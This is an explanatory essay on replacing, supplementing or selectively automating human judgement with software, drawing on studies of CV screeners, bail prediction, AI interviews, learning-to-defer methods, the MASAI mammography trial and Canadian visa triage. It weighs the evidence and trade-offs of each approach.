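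If committee members followed their instructions, GRADE supplemented their judgement, though only barely for most low-scored applicants. If they had stopped opening those applicants' files, GRADE would have replaced their judgement, and the scores alone might not have revealed the change. The pressure to hurry grew as applications later passed 1,200 a year. Waters and Miikkulainen expected future committees to check more files and fully review fewer. They also expected the program to improve as it learned from new decisions, but GRADE itself would have influenced the decisions made after 2013.

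The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020 and announced this in December, after critics had attacked the program on Twitter. According to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020), the department first mentioned the potential for bias and later said the system had become difficult to maintain. Miikkulainen defended GRADE by pointing to an experiment in which the program received data on gender and ethnic origin and gave them no weight. Critics answered that an applicant's university and letters can reveal some of the same information. Manish Raghavan, who studies bias in algorithms, told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that nobody seemed to have audited how scores differed between demographic groups.

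The employer with 1,000 applications could not copy GRADE's safeguard within its 50 hours. If each check took three minutes, a fifth of a 15-minute reading, checking the 800 rejected applications would add 40 hours to the 50 that staff already spend on the shortlist.

### Tests of CV screeners

GRADE applied fixed weights to an applicant's data. Many newer screening tools use language models, and their scores can vary even when nothing about the applicant has changed. In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two such tools, Talenteria and Manatal. Researchers created ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and two members of staff applied to them repeatedly with the same CVs (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026).

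Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports that Talenteria gave the same legal CV scores between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10. The researchers later set the software to reject anyone below 6, so a CV with that range of scores could pass or fail by chance. The automatic sorting also sent two technologist applications with a score of 2.83 to the reject folder but didn't reject others with the same score. In a separate test of Talenteria's AI interviewer, identical scripted answers for the legal job scored anywhere from 4.9 to 6.0.

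Talenteria replied that it had since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 models to the GPT-5 family, changed its scoring and let recruiters override the scores. It also pointed out that two qualified people may weigh the same CV differently. GRADE's records support this, since human reviewers came within 0.2 points of each other on a five-point scale only about half the time. Privacy International answered that people can at least explain their reasons. Privacy International's test used only two people's CVs and had no human readers for comparison, so it shows that the scores were unstable but not that recruiters would have been more consistent.

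Random variation is also fairly easy to reduce. An employer could have the software score each CV ten times and use the average. This wouldn't remove a consistent preference for one kind of CV, and Privacy International found signs of that too. Both tools rated CVs written by ChatGPT above those written by Privacy International's staff, even though the ChatGPT versions still contained unfilled placeholders where a degree or dissertation topic should have been.

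Talenteria's explanation is that a CV tailored to a job description contains more matching terms. That is plausible, because the researchers had pasted the whole advertisement into ChatGPT. But Talenteria used OpenAI's models to score CVs that ChatGPT, also an OpenAI product, had written, so the software may also have scored text in its own style higher, as in the experiments by Xu and colleagues described earlier. Privacy International's test can't separate these explanations. In Xu and colleagues' hiring simulations, the disadvantage for people who wrote their own CVs was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

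Results were less consistent when models compared CVs they had written with CVs written by other models. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own, while GPT-4o showed no consistent preference. Xu and colleagues warn that over many rounds of hiring, the style of the dominant models could become entrenched among applicants. Among other remedies, they suggest having several models vote, including smaller ones that are worse at recognising their own writing.

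A recruiter could detect a bias like this only by reading the plainer CVs that the software rejected, because the 200 on her shortlist are all competent.

Software can also give a good answer a low score. Talenteria's tool let employers ask "knockout" questions that disqualify anyone who gives an unsatisfactory answer. When Privacy International asked which programming languages an applicant knew, the expected answer was Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript. The test applicant listed Rust, JavaScript, C++, Python and SQL and received one star out of four, partly because Java and C# were missing. A technical recruiter would probably have guessed that this person could learn them. Talenteria said knockout questions are meant for strict requirements, such as a licence or the right to work in a country, but this guidance wasn't on the trial version's set-up page.

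### Whether applicants are owed a reader

Some critics would still object to screening by software even if it wrongly screened out no more suitable people than a human reader would, because they think people are owed a human judgement on decisions that matter this much to them. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observes that European law has embraced this idea and American law is moving towards it, but that no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely.

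One argument that preselection is already the decision starts from the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this kind of justice. GRADE, for example, calculated a number for each university from how often the committee had admitted earlier applicants from there. A new applicant couldn't change that number, but a human reader could at least notice if the applicant was unlike the earlier ones.

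People generalise too. The Texas committee also cared about universities' reputations, which is partly why those reputations predicted its decisions so well. A recruiter with three minutes per CV may look at little besides the name of the last employer. If applicants are owed a hearing, it has to be long enough for the reader to notice what is unusual about them, and the employer in the example does not have time to read 1,000 applications that carefully.

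Applicants seem to value a human decision for more than its accuracy. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered safeguards such as an explanation or an appeal.

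Job seekers were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system with a human involved than one where AI decided alone. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the likelihood by 28.5 points, and the gap between the two effects is too small to distinguish from chance. The software in the worked example also screened out 30 of the 100 suitable applicants, so job seekers valued human involvement about as much as they would value reducing that number to 10.

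Wang and colleagues found that people didn't value safeguards more when a system made more mistakes. An appeal to a human reviewer was worth about 16 percentage points, and its value hardly changed as the error rate rose. If people wanted safeguards only to correct mistakes, that value should have risen too, so the result fits the idea that people value a hearing partly for its own sake. They may also have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made so many mistakes, and the experiment can't rule that out.

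Another result is awkward for critics of preselection. In some of the systems, AI only made suggestions to a human who decided, while in others it screened applicants first and a human decided afterwards. Job seekers preferred the first arrangement by only three percentage points, even though in the second no human sees the applications the AI rejects. Perhaps most of them don't mind preselection as long as a human makes the final choice. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* likewise reports that the public was generally comfortable with automated CV filtering. But the second arrangement was described to job seekers only as "AI screens applicants first, human decides", and some may not have realised that no human would see their application if the AI rejected it.

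The choices were also hypothetical, and respondents gave up nothing to get the safeguards. People who have encountered these systems can feel more strongly. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 blind and low-vision job seekers, who described AI hiring systems that misrepresented their professional identities and made for dehumanising interactions. Surveys and interviews can show what applicants want, but they can't settle employers' obligations to them.

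An employer that can't read every application could promise that a person will read the application of any rejected applicant who asks. If 40 of the 800 asked, this would take ten hours, the same as the random audit. It might also find more people who are suitable, because some applicants will know about something in their file that a program could easily misread. But asking takes almost no effort, and if all 800 asked, the staff would need 200 hours.

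## The case for letting software decide where it predicts better

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions that experts made about people after studying their files with predictions made by putting a few facts from the files into a formula. He found about twenty studies of outcomes such as success in training and reoffending after release, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were clearly more accurate in only a few studies. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) quotes another survey, by Hastie and Dawes, which concluded that expert judgements are "virtually never better than a mechanical judgment rule".

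Some people conclude that it can be right to replace human judgement with software. They can agree with critics of preselection that no person judges an applicant whom software screens out, but reply that a person would have judged her less accurately. Their argument applies only when the decision depends on a prediction, such as who will repay a loan or stay in a job, and the software predicts better than the people it would replace.

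Formulas predict better than experts partly because experts are inconsistent, while a formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and a co-author point out that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge varies from day to day. Recruiters also have little chance to be consistent. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV, so an applicant's chances may depend on who opens her file.

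Not every program beats people, though. In an experiment by Dressel and Farid, 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment with much the same result, but found that algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. The algorithms' lead was largest when participants didn't learn straight away whether each guess was right, and recruiters seldom get such quick feedback.

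### Outcomes that nobody sees

Dressel and Farid could score both the software's predictions and people's because they knew what each defendant had gone on to do. An employer doesn't know how the applicants it rejected would have performed, and a court can't observe whether a defendant in jail would have missed his hearing if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for the people whom earlier decision-makers selected. It can lead evaluators to overrate bad software or dismiss useful information.

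Shafiq (2026), in *Decision Traces*, studied 10,765 insurance agents hired by one American company, using data from a product that Shafiq's own firm sells. Agents with insurance experience reached a sales target less often (28%) than agents without it (34%), and none of the 3,597 CV keywords tested significantly predicted success. Experience could still be a good sign among applicants as a whole, because managers may have hired inexperienced people only when something else about them was impressive. The data don't include the inexperienced people they turned away.

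Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) avoided the problem for bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Judges in New York City decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, and the law there directs them to consider the risk that a defendant won't return to court. The researchers trained a program to predict that risk from defendants' records.

Their method relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. The program starts with the lenient judge's 90 and jails the ten with the highest predicted risk. Each group now has 80 people free, and the researchers know what all of them did, because the program chose only among people the lenient judge had released. If fewer of the program's 80 missed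 court than of the strict judge's 80, the program chose better.

The program did choose better. In a broader simulation, it could have reduced failures to appear, the paper's main measure of crime, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges because the program would have released some people whom the judges jailed, and the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved from the behaviour of released defendants with similar records.

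Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports on a later study by Ashesh Rambachan, who estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct. This doesn't establish that every judge would do worse than software, so a court could reasonably want to limit the discretion of some judges and leave the others alone.

### Managers and recruiters against software

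Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that recruit for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies gradually introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but let managers hire whomever they liked. Retention mattered a great deal to the companies because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, often after weeks of paid training. Workers hired with the help of the test stayed about 25% longer.

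Managers still made the decisions, so this gain supports using software as a supplement. The argument for replacement rests on what happened when managers overrode the test, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among the 445 managers, an override rate one standard deviation higher went with hires staying about 6% less time. If managers had overridden the test because they noticed something it missed, those who did so often should have made better hires.

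Managers sometimes hired an applicant they had passed over in an earlier month, so the researchers had outcomes for a few of the people initially rejected. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants whom managers had hired ahead of them. They stayed only 4% longer than yellow applicants, a difference that could be chance. Hoffman and colleagues also had data on output per hour from six companies, and found no sign that managers who overrode the test more often got more productive workers in exchange.

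The study's data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned her down would look as if she had overridden the test. None of the companies took the hiring decision away from its managers, so the study didn't test the effect of doing so. Hoffman and colleagues add that managers' impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment at a large company that trained software to predict which applicants for software-engineering jobs would pass its interviews. The software then randomly overrode experienced screeners' decisions about whom to interview. Some applicants whom the screeners would have rejected therefore got interviews, and the interviewers didn't know how applicants had been chosen. This deals directly with the selective-labels problem, because the company could see how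 those applicants performed.

Candidates chosen only by the software were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than candidates chosen by both the software and the screeners. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and more productive once hired. The gains came from applicants whom recruiters tend to undervalue, such as those without an elite degree, a referral or previous experience. Cowgill found no group of candidates on whom human screeners did better. A simple formula could reproduce 70% to 90% of the software's advantage, much as Meehl would have expected. However, finding the right weights may have required the more complex model.

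Cowgill's experiment is better evidence for replacement than a comparison of past records, but it covers one kind of job at one location of one company. The company also wanted to hire every engineer who met its standard. An employer with five posts has to rank suitable people against each other, and software that is good at judging whether someone meets a standard may be less good at ranking.

Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at another large American company. Its recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs alone, and the company hired about a tenth of those it interviewed. The researchers built two programs to choose interviewees. The conventional one picks applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired. The exploring one ranks applicants by the most optimistic plausible estimate of that chance,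 which favours those whose chances are more uncertain.

Suppose two applicants, Anna and Ben, each have an estimated 10% chance. The company has interviewed hundreds of people like Anna, so the plausible range for her is 9% to 11%. It has interviewed very few people like Ben, so his range is 2% to 25%. The exploring program chooses Ben, because he may turn out to be very good and the company will learn something about people like him either way.

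| Who chooses the interviewees | Interviewees hired | Interviewees who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional program | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring program | 27% | 24.3% |

The company never used these programs, so Li and colleagues had to estimate the programs' hire rates. They inferred how applicants without interviews would have done from the results of interviewed applicants with similar CVs. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted some quality that the data left out, but two checks suggest they hadn't. Among interviewed applicants, the programs' scores predicted who was hired, while the recruiters' apparent preferences hardly did. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the applicants strict recruiters chose did no better than the ones lenient recruiters chose.

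### AI interviews with a person deciding

In all these hiring studies, the software worked from answers or facts that applicants had already supplied. AI can also gather new information by interviewing applicants, while people still make the final choice. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested this in the Chicago Booth experiment mentioned earlier, with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. Some applicants spoke to a human recruiter, some spoke to an AI voice agent, and some could choose between them. Human recruiters then assessed every interview. The AI interviews led to more job offers and a 17% increase in the share of applicants who took a job and still held it after 30 days.

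*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on junior technical jobs at micro1, a recruitment platform with which two of the authors are affiliated. An AI interviewed applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and wrote a report on their skills. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned the 1,108 people who completed this interview to recruiters who saw the report or to recruiters who saw only the CV and a keyword score. A hiring manager then interviewed the 140 finalists without knowing which recruiters had shortlisted them. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others.

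The report was useful partly as a check on what applicants claimed. The second experiment added the AI interview to an ordinary recruitment round with 34,493 applicants. About 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill on their CV but showed no proficiency in it. Finalists passed 54% of the time with the AI interview and 34% without it. But each group had only 35 finalists, and the difference can be distinguished from chance only after adjusting for the candidates' characteristics. Aka and colleagues had no data on how people from either experiment performed in the job.

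Only a quarter of the applicants invited to the AI interview in that second experiment completed it. Recruiters were free to shortlist the other 19,133 but in practice didn't consider them. The interview supplemented human judgement for applicants who completed it but worked much like preselection for the rest, even though no program had rejected them. It also moved work onto applicants, who by Aka and colleagues' estimate spent about 53 hours for every hour that recruiters saved.

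It is unclear whether employers lose good people this way. Aka and colleagues found that an applicant's predicted performance did little to explain who dropped out. They also summarise *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment with roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs, in which a compulsory AI-assessed interview cut the number who continued by about 53%. The interview especially deterred women and the most qualified applicants. But the AI's assessments predicted applicants' later success in finding work substantially better than human recruiters did. An employer using such interviews could therefore judge its applicants better while losing some of the most qualified.

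### What the software predicts

The case for replacement depends on choosing the right outcome to predict. The program in the bail study predicted whether defendants would return to court, but a judge may also care what jail would do to a defendant's children. In the studies by Cowgill and by Li and colleagues, the software predicted the company's judgement of a candidate, so, like GRADE, it could reproduce the evaluators' prejudices.

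A defender can reply that the human screeners were also trying to pick people who would pass those interviews, so they were no closer to measuring true ability. The software also did well on measures beyond the interview. The candidates it chose in Cowgill's study were more productive on the job, and Li and colleagues found, in a small group of employees, that higher scores from their programs were associated with better performance ratings and more promotions. The objection is stronger for bail, where a judge can consider something the program ignores. But critics would still have to show that judges' departures from the prediction serve that consideration and aren't just noise.

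Cowgill models when software trained on past decisions copies their bias. Suppose recruiters strongly prefer graduates of famous universities, 20% of whom pass the interview, but occasionally interview someone else on a whim. If they have interviewed 50 such candidates and 15 passed (30%), the software can learn from these results that the recruiters' preference was wrong. If they had never interviewed anyone else, the software would have no results for other candidates and would probably repeat the recruiters' mistake. Inconsistency, the main complaint against human judgement, therefore also allows software to improve on it. But if interviewers mark a group down severely enough, no amount of inconsistency in who gets an interview will correct the bias.

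An employer that lets consistent software make the whole choice also loses this accidental source of evidence. The exploring program is one way to replace it. By Li and colleagues' estimates, exploring lowered the hire rate from 32% to 27%, but the company learned the outcomes for people it would otherwise have known little about. Interviewing rejected applicants at random would be less efficient because, as in the earlier audit example, few of them would be suitable.

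Another objection is that software repeats the same error in every case. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large experiment in which leading AI models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men even when qualifications were identical. A prejudiced recruiter affects only the applications she handles, and someone she rejects may find a different recruiter at another firm. But if many firms use the same model, that applicant may face the same bias at each of them.

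Errors of this kind are at least easier to detect in software. An employer can submit thousands of CVs that differ only in the name and compare the scores, then repeat the test after each update. It can't do that to a recruiter without her noticing. Correcting one program may also be simpler than retraining fifty people. But an undetected error does more harm when a program is widely used, so the case for replacement is much weaker when nobody tests the program an employer buys.

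### The Peruvian case-assignment experiment

Software can also do worse than the people it replaces. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts prepare cases against companies suspected of breaking the rules. Managers had always assigned cases to analysts. In 2023 the agency tried an algorithm that assigned them by complexity, deadline and expected processing time, and evened out workloads. The researchers randomly divided the analysts between the two methods, and the final sample had 1,405 cases and 95 analysts.

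About 40% of all cases finished on time, and the algorithm reduced that share by roughly five percentage points. The evidence for the drop is fairly weak, because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level and only after controlling for differences between cases and analysts. Fines and appeals didn't clearly change, so the analysts who received their cases from managers don't seem to have worked faster by being careless.

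The managers seem to have done better because they matched cases to people. When managers assigned cases, experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to receive a complex one, compared with three points under the algorithm. Nearly all the loss in timely completion under the algorithm came from complex cases. Managers also knew things that the agency's data didn't record, such as who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure.

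Defenders of software can fairly answer that this was a poor algorithm. The agency hadn't yet hired 34 of the analysts when the algorithm drew up its lists, so the algorithm couldn't take their abilities into account. The agency also picked the list with the highest projected productivity without first checking that such projections beat the managers' choices. A program that used analysts' experience might have closed much of the gap. The managers may also have done unusually well because the experiment left them fewer analysts than normal to consider.

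The same software helped when it did not change the managers' decisions. For a random selection of cases, it displayed suggested completion dates, which raised timely completion by about four percentage points, mostly among cases that managers had assigned. Ferreira and Cermeño León did not test letting managers change a list proposed by the algorithm, which they note might work differently.

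## The case for automating clear cases and leaving unclear ones to people

With selective automation, an organisation gives some cases to software and others to people, aiming to use the strengths of both. In the Peruvian experiment, nearly all of the managers' advantage over the algorithm came from complex cases. In other settings, people may be better at some kinds of case even where software is better on average.

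Supporters of this approach accept that software replaces human judgement on the clear cases. They argue that a person would nearly always reach the same decision, and that staff do more good on cases where the answer is in doubt. The organisation then needs a rule for which cases are clear enough to automate.

### When a review is worth its price

The rule comes from machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) looked for the way to read smudged or badly printed characters with the lowest expected penalty for mistakes. The machine could reject a character instead of guessing. Under what engineers now call Chow's rule, it answers only if its chance of error is lower than the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error.

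*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no decision in which declining to answer is a fifth as bad as answering wrongly. The software should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answer no if it is below 20%, and otherwise decline to answer. Probabilities of 88% and 96% both lead to a yes, so the software only has to place each case on the correct side of each threshold.

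Chow's rule gives every rejection the same cost. In an office, however, a rejected case goes to a person, who also makes mistakes. Suppose a wrong decision costs an agency 500, a human review costs 20 in staff time, and the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time. The expected cost of a review is then 20 plus 10% of 500, or 70. If the software decides alone, the expected cost is 500 times its chance of error. That equals 70 when the chance of error is 14%, so the software should decide alone below 14% and pass the case to the reviewer above it.

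| Reviewer's error rate | Expected cost of a review | Software should decide alone if its chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 4% |
| 5% | 45 | 9% |
| 10% | 70 | 14% |
| 20% | 120 | 24% |

If the employer with 1,000 applications applied the 14% threshold to hiring, a program could reject all of them unread. Only 100 of the applicants are suitable, so rejecting everyone is wrong just 10% of the time, which is below the threshold. This absurd result comes from assigning the same cost to both kinds of error. If missing a suitable applicant costs 2,000 and interviewing an unsuitable one costs 100, a review is worth paying for when an applicant has more than about a 1.7% chance of being suitable.

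That would probably include many of the 800 applicants the software screened out in the earlier example, since their average score was 4%. But the rule assumes that the employer can buy as many reviews as it likes at 20 each, and this employer has only 50 hours. Once the hours run out, it has to reject applicants unread even if the rule would send them to a reviewer.

### Matching cases to people

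A reviewer's error rate also varies from case to case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a program that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the program should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues call their approach learning to defer, and prove that it reduces to Chow's kind of rejection when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

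Deferral can also affect fairness. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased program should defer to the doctor less often for that group. In experiments with simulated decision-makers, Madras and colleagues found that deferring improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system even when the decision-maker was biased or inconsistent.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how software can learn from past cases when to defer to an expert. If reviews are free, it should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the software's best answer. The method adds "defer" to the list of possible answers and, during training, rewards that answer on every case the expert got right.

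Software trained this way can specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases that a simple program can't fit at the same time. If the program learns without regard to the expert, it does badly on both. If the expert already handles the larger group perfectly, the program can leave that group to the expert and learn the smaller one well. Later work, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) summarises, extends the method to several experts. The Peruvian managers did something similar when they gave complex cases to experienced analysts.

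The method needs past cases for which the organisation has both the expert's answer and the correct one, so the selective-labels problem makes it hard to use in hiring.

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) also ask how to divide a fixed amount of human effort among cases, including which cases should get none. They tried this on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the software about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them reduced the error rate to roughly 3.5%.

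The combination did better partly because doctors were less likely to err than the software on about 5% of the photographs. It also let more than one doctor look at each photograph left to people, without taking more of the doctors' time in total. This is the focus mechanism again, with the saved time going to the hardest cases. But Raghu and colleagues calculated the gain from grades that doctors had already given, so they didn't observe doctors working under the new arrangement.

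An agency may consider a mistake by software worse than the same mistake by a person. If it counts the software's errors as ten times worse, the 14% threshold in the example falls to 1.4%. There may still be many cases to automate. Raghu and colleagues could pick out a group of photographs, 44% of the total, on which the software made no errors.

### The fact-checking experiment

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured how people behave when they share cases with software. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, and the software gave each statement a calibrated probability *x* of being true. Software deciding alone would answer "true" when *x* is 0.8 and "false" when *x* is 0.2, and would be right 80% of the time in both cases. Its accuracy is therefore the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*, written max(*x*, 1 −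 *x*).

Agarwal and colleagues write V(*x*) for the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing *x*. A person should decide when V(*x*) is higher than max(*x*, 1 − *x*), and the software should decide when it is lower. A perfectly rational person who wanted to be right would never do worse than the software, because she could always copy its answer. Real people may do worse, and only an experiment can show at which values of *x* they do.

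The approach assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees, not on how the organisation chose which cases to send her or how much of the software's information to reveal. If this is true, the researchers can measure V once and predict the accuracy of untested arrangements.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy also raised their chance of winning $20. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, produced the probabilities without internet access, and the researchers calibrated them against the known answers.

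People did better than the software when its prediction was uncertain. At *x* = 0.5 they were right 62% of the time, while the software could have done no better than chance. But below 0.33 and above 0.69, people who had seen the software's answer did worse than if they had copied it. The best arrangement was therefore to let the software decide those cases and give people the statements in between, along with the scores.

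Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict the accuracy of several arrangements. They registered the ones they would test and ran the second stage in September 2024 with new participants, who each judged 40 statements.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Second-stage accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides clear cases, people decide the rest and see the scores | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Software decides clear cases, people decide the rest without scores | 74.8% | 74.7% |
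| People decide everything and see every score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Software decides everything | 73.3% | – |
| People decide everything without scores | 67.3% | 68.9% |

In the second stage, the best mix was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than software alone and 2.6 points more accurate than people who saw every score. These gains are modest but larger than chance would explain. Showing people the scores on the unclear cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases well. An organisation could therefore let people judge the unclear cases without seeing the scores and lose almost no accuracy.

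The mix also saved a lot of time. People who judged every statement with the scores in view took 44.6 seconds on each. Under the best mix, human time fell to an average of about 20 seconds across all statements. The software handled a little over half of them alone, so people still spent roughly 44 seconds on each one they judged.

People did worse than the software on clear cases mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weigh the software's score properly would have added only 0.1. People also spent less time on statements when the software was confident, but this made their own judgement only slightly worse.

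Professionals may behave differently. An earlier study, which also involved Agarwal and Moehring, found that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI but were not overconfident in their own judgement. An organisation would therefore need to measure V for its own staff before choosing cut-offs, rather than assume that this experiment's 0.33 and 0.69 apply.

### The same people with a better model

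Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. They ran Sol on 5,000 of the statements and combined its scores with the V they had measured in 2024, so they needed no new participants.

With web search, Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best mix of Sol and people raised accuracy only to 86.7%. It left 13.9% of the statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Most of those statements were near the edges of the range, where people are barely better than the software. If people had decided every statement with Sol's scores in front of them, accuracy would have been 83.0%, lower than Sol's alone.

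These figures probably understate how good Sol is. When the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors, 12 involved wrong or ambiguous answers in the database. The estimate also assumes that people would respond to Sol's scores as they did to GPT-4o's. They might come to trust a model that is nearly always right, and so do better with its help than estimated.

The small gain may not justify the human work. With GPT-4o, the mix sends about 455 of every 1,000 statements to people and gets 23 more right than software alone, so each avoided error takes about 20 reviews. At the prices in the earlier example, avoiding an error costs about 400 and saves 500. With Sol, about 139 reviews avoid three or four errors, so avoiding each one costs about 700 or more, which exceeds the 500 saved. An agency with these prices would send people only the few statements Sol is most uncertain about.

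### Mammograms with one reader or two

The best field evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

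*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group had only one reader each. That is about 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, consistent with the 44% fall in reading work reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in the AI group still found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0 in the comparison group.

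Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The final results therefore focus on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no change in the rate of false alarms.

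The MASAI trial supports putting human effort where the risk is, but it didn't test letting software decide alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the mammograms and how much came from marking suspicious areas.

In a Spanish study that went further, software classed about two-thirds of mammograms as low risk, and the AI strategy counted these as normal without a radiologist's reading. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this strategy found 15% more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women for further tests. The researchers ran it alongside ordinary double reading, so radiologists still read the low-risk mammograms.

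Researchers in Norway applied software to 30,724 past breast screening examinations. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), an editorial on their study, describes a possible arrangement that would reduce human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on what radiologists would do with the time saved, and they may not save much. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* points out that reading a mammogram takes only 30 to 60 seconds, so even halving this work has a low to moderate effect on total workload at Norwegian breast centres.

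A much larger trial is starting in England, where nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Approving but not refusing

Canada's immigration department automates part of the decision on routine visitor visa applications. It began in 2018 with online applications from China and India and later added other countries. If the software classes an application as routine, it approves the applicant's eligibility, and an officer checks only whether something else, such as a criminal record, rules the person out. Officers assess all other applications in full. The software can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

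Automating clear cases changes who bears the errors. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a visa, of whom 800 are eligible, and officers wrongly decide 10% of cases among both eligible and ineligible applicants. Suppose software then approves 600 applications, including ten from ineligible people, and leaves the other 400 to the officers.

| Error | Officers decide all 1,000 | Software approves 600 and officers decide 400 |
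|---|---|---|
| Eligible person refused | 80 | 21 |
| Ineligible person approved | 20 | 29 |

Wrongful refusals fall by almost three-quarters, but wrongful approvals rise by nearly half. Wrongful refusals harm applicants, while wrongful approvals harm the country or its taxpayers, if they harm anyone. Many people would welcome this trade-off, because a refused applicant can do much less about a mistake than a government can.

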